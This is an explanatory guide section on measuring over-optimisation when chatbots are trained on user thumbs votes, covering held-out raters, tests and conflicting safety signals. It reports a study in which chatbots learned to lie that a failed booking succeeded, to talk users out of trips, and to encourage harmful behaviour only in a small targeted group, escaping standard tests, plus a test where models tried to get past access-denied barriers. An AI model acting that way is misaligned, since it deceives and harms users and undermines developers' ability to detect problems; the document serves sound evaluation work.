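Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs votes from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to vote down replies that mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to persuade users that they didn't want the trip.

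In another task, users talked about personal problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, a random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from those users, so an average would hardly show the change in the trained chatbot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed it too. With 2% of users rewarding bad advice, the trained chatbot's scores on those tests were no different from the original's.

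Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

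The study used simulated users designed to reward harmful replies, so its results don't show how often this happens in real products. Still, they show that developers who train on thumbs votes can't rely on average scores or general tests to find the damage. These developers should also test the chatbot on conversations like those it trained on and report results separately for vulnerable users. Paid ratings carry less of this risk because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

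### Keeping raters, requests and tests out of training

A team can measure over-optimisation by keeping some evidence out of training. For example, it can train a chatbot on scores from one group of raters and have a second group also rate the answers, without ever using the second group's scores in training.

| Training so far | Gain with the training raters | Gain with the held-out raters |
|---|---|---|
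| A quarter | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Half | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| All | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The team should use the version from halfway through, even though its first group of raters preferred the final one.

Holding out raters is not enough if they follow the same guidelines as the training raters, a problem that also affected Google's comparison with Bing. The team should also keep other kinds of evidence out of training, such as pharmacists' judgements or surveys of users a week later. It should hold out whole subjects and users too, since a held-out question about ibuprofen and warfarin is of little use if the training data contains the same question reworded.

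A held-out test also becomes less reliable if the team keeps using it to choose between versions. As with private testing on Arena, the best of many scores is probably inflated by luck, so the team should score the winner again on requests it hasn't used before and regularly replace part of the test. It can train on the old requests as long as it stops using them as evidence.

OpenAI used several of these methods for GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether the model could be talked into unsafe answers. Half of the attempts in its fixed tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also retired tests that recent models had almost fully solved, and wrote some new ones after training ended. One of the new tests presented the model with a barrier, such as an access-denied message. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around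 the barrier in 64% of trials, compared with 19% for Astra.

Since the test did not exist during training, OpenAI could not have trained Astra on it. But OpenAI's staff designed both the training and the test, and they may have overlooked the same problems in each. OpenAI warns that even if the model has no failures on the test, it may still violate some restrictions elsewhere.

### What to do when signals conflict

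A conflict between signals may come from a faulty test. In April 2026, OpenAI looked into a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content and found that the test had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which the company's rules allow. The September report on Astra corrected its health scores because staff had set up the tests incorrectly. A team should rule out such errors first, whether the results are good or bad.

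Sometimes two sound tests disagree because they measure different things. In August 2026, OpenAI simulated long conversations about self-harm with users designed to provoke bad replies. In these tests, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it would replace. OpenAI found no such increase in its experiments with real users. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the difference.

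The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, because its users were much more difficult than most real ones. The live experiment may also have been too small to detect it. If harmful replies rose from 1 to 3 in every 10,000 conversations, a trial with 20,000 conversations for each version would produce about two harmful replies with the old version and six with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI does not give the size of its experiment, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is more likely. For a danger as serious as self-harm, a team should settle the question before release if it can.

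The team in the opening example should start by repeating its sycophancy test on new requests. If the score is still close to −1.0, reviewers should read conversations in which users gave a thumbs-up to an answer that failed the test. Suppose they find that the chatbot often agrees with people who are wrong. The team could then train another version without the thumbs signal and measure it again:

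| Signal | With thumbs in training | Without thumbs in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rater scores | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Thumbs votes | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Automated tests | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophancy test | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.30 | +0.28 |

The averages are almost the same, but only the second version passes every floor. The team can also trust its thumbs score more, because it kept the votes out of training.
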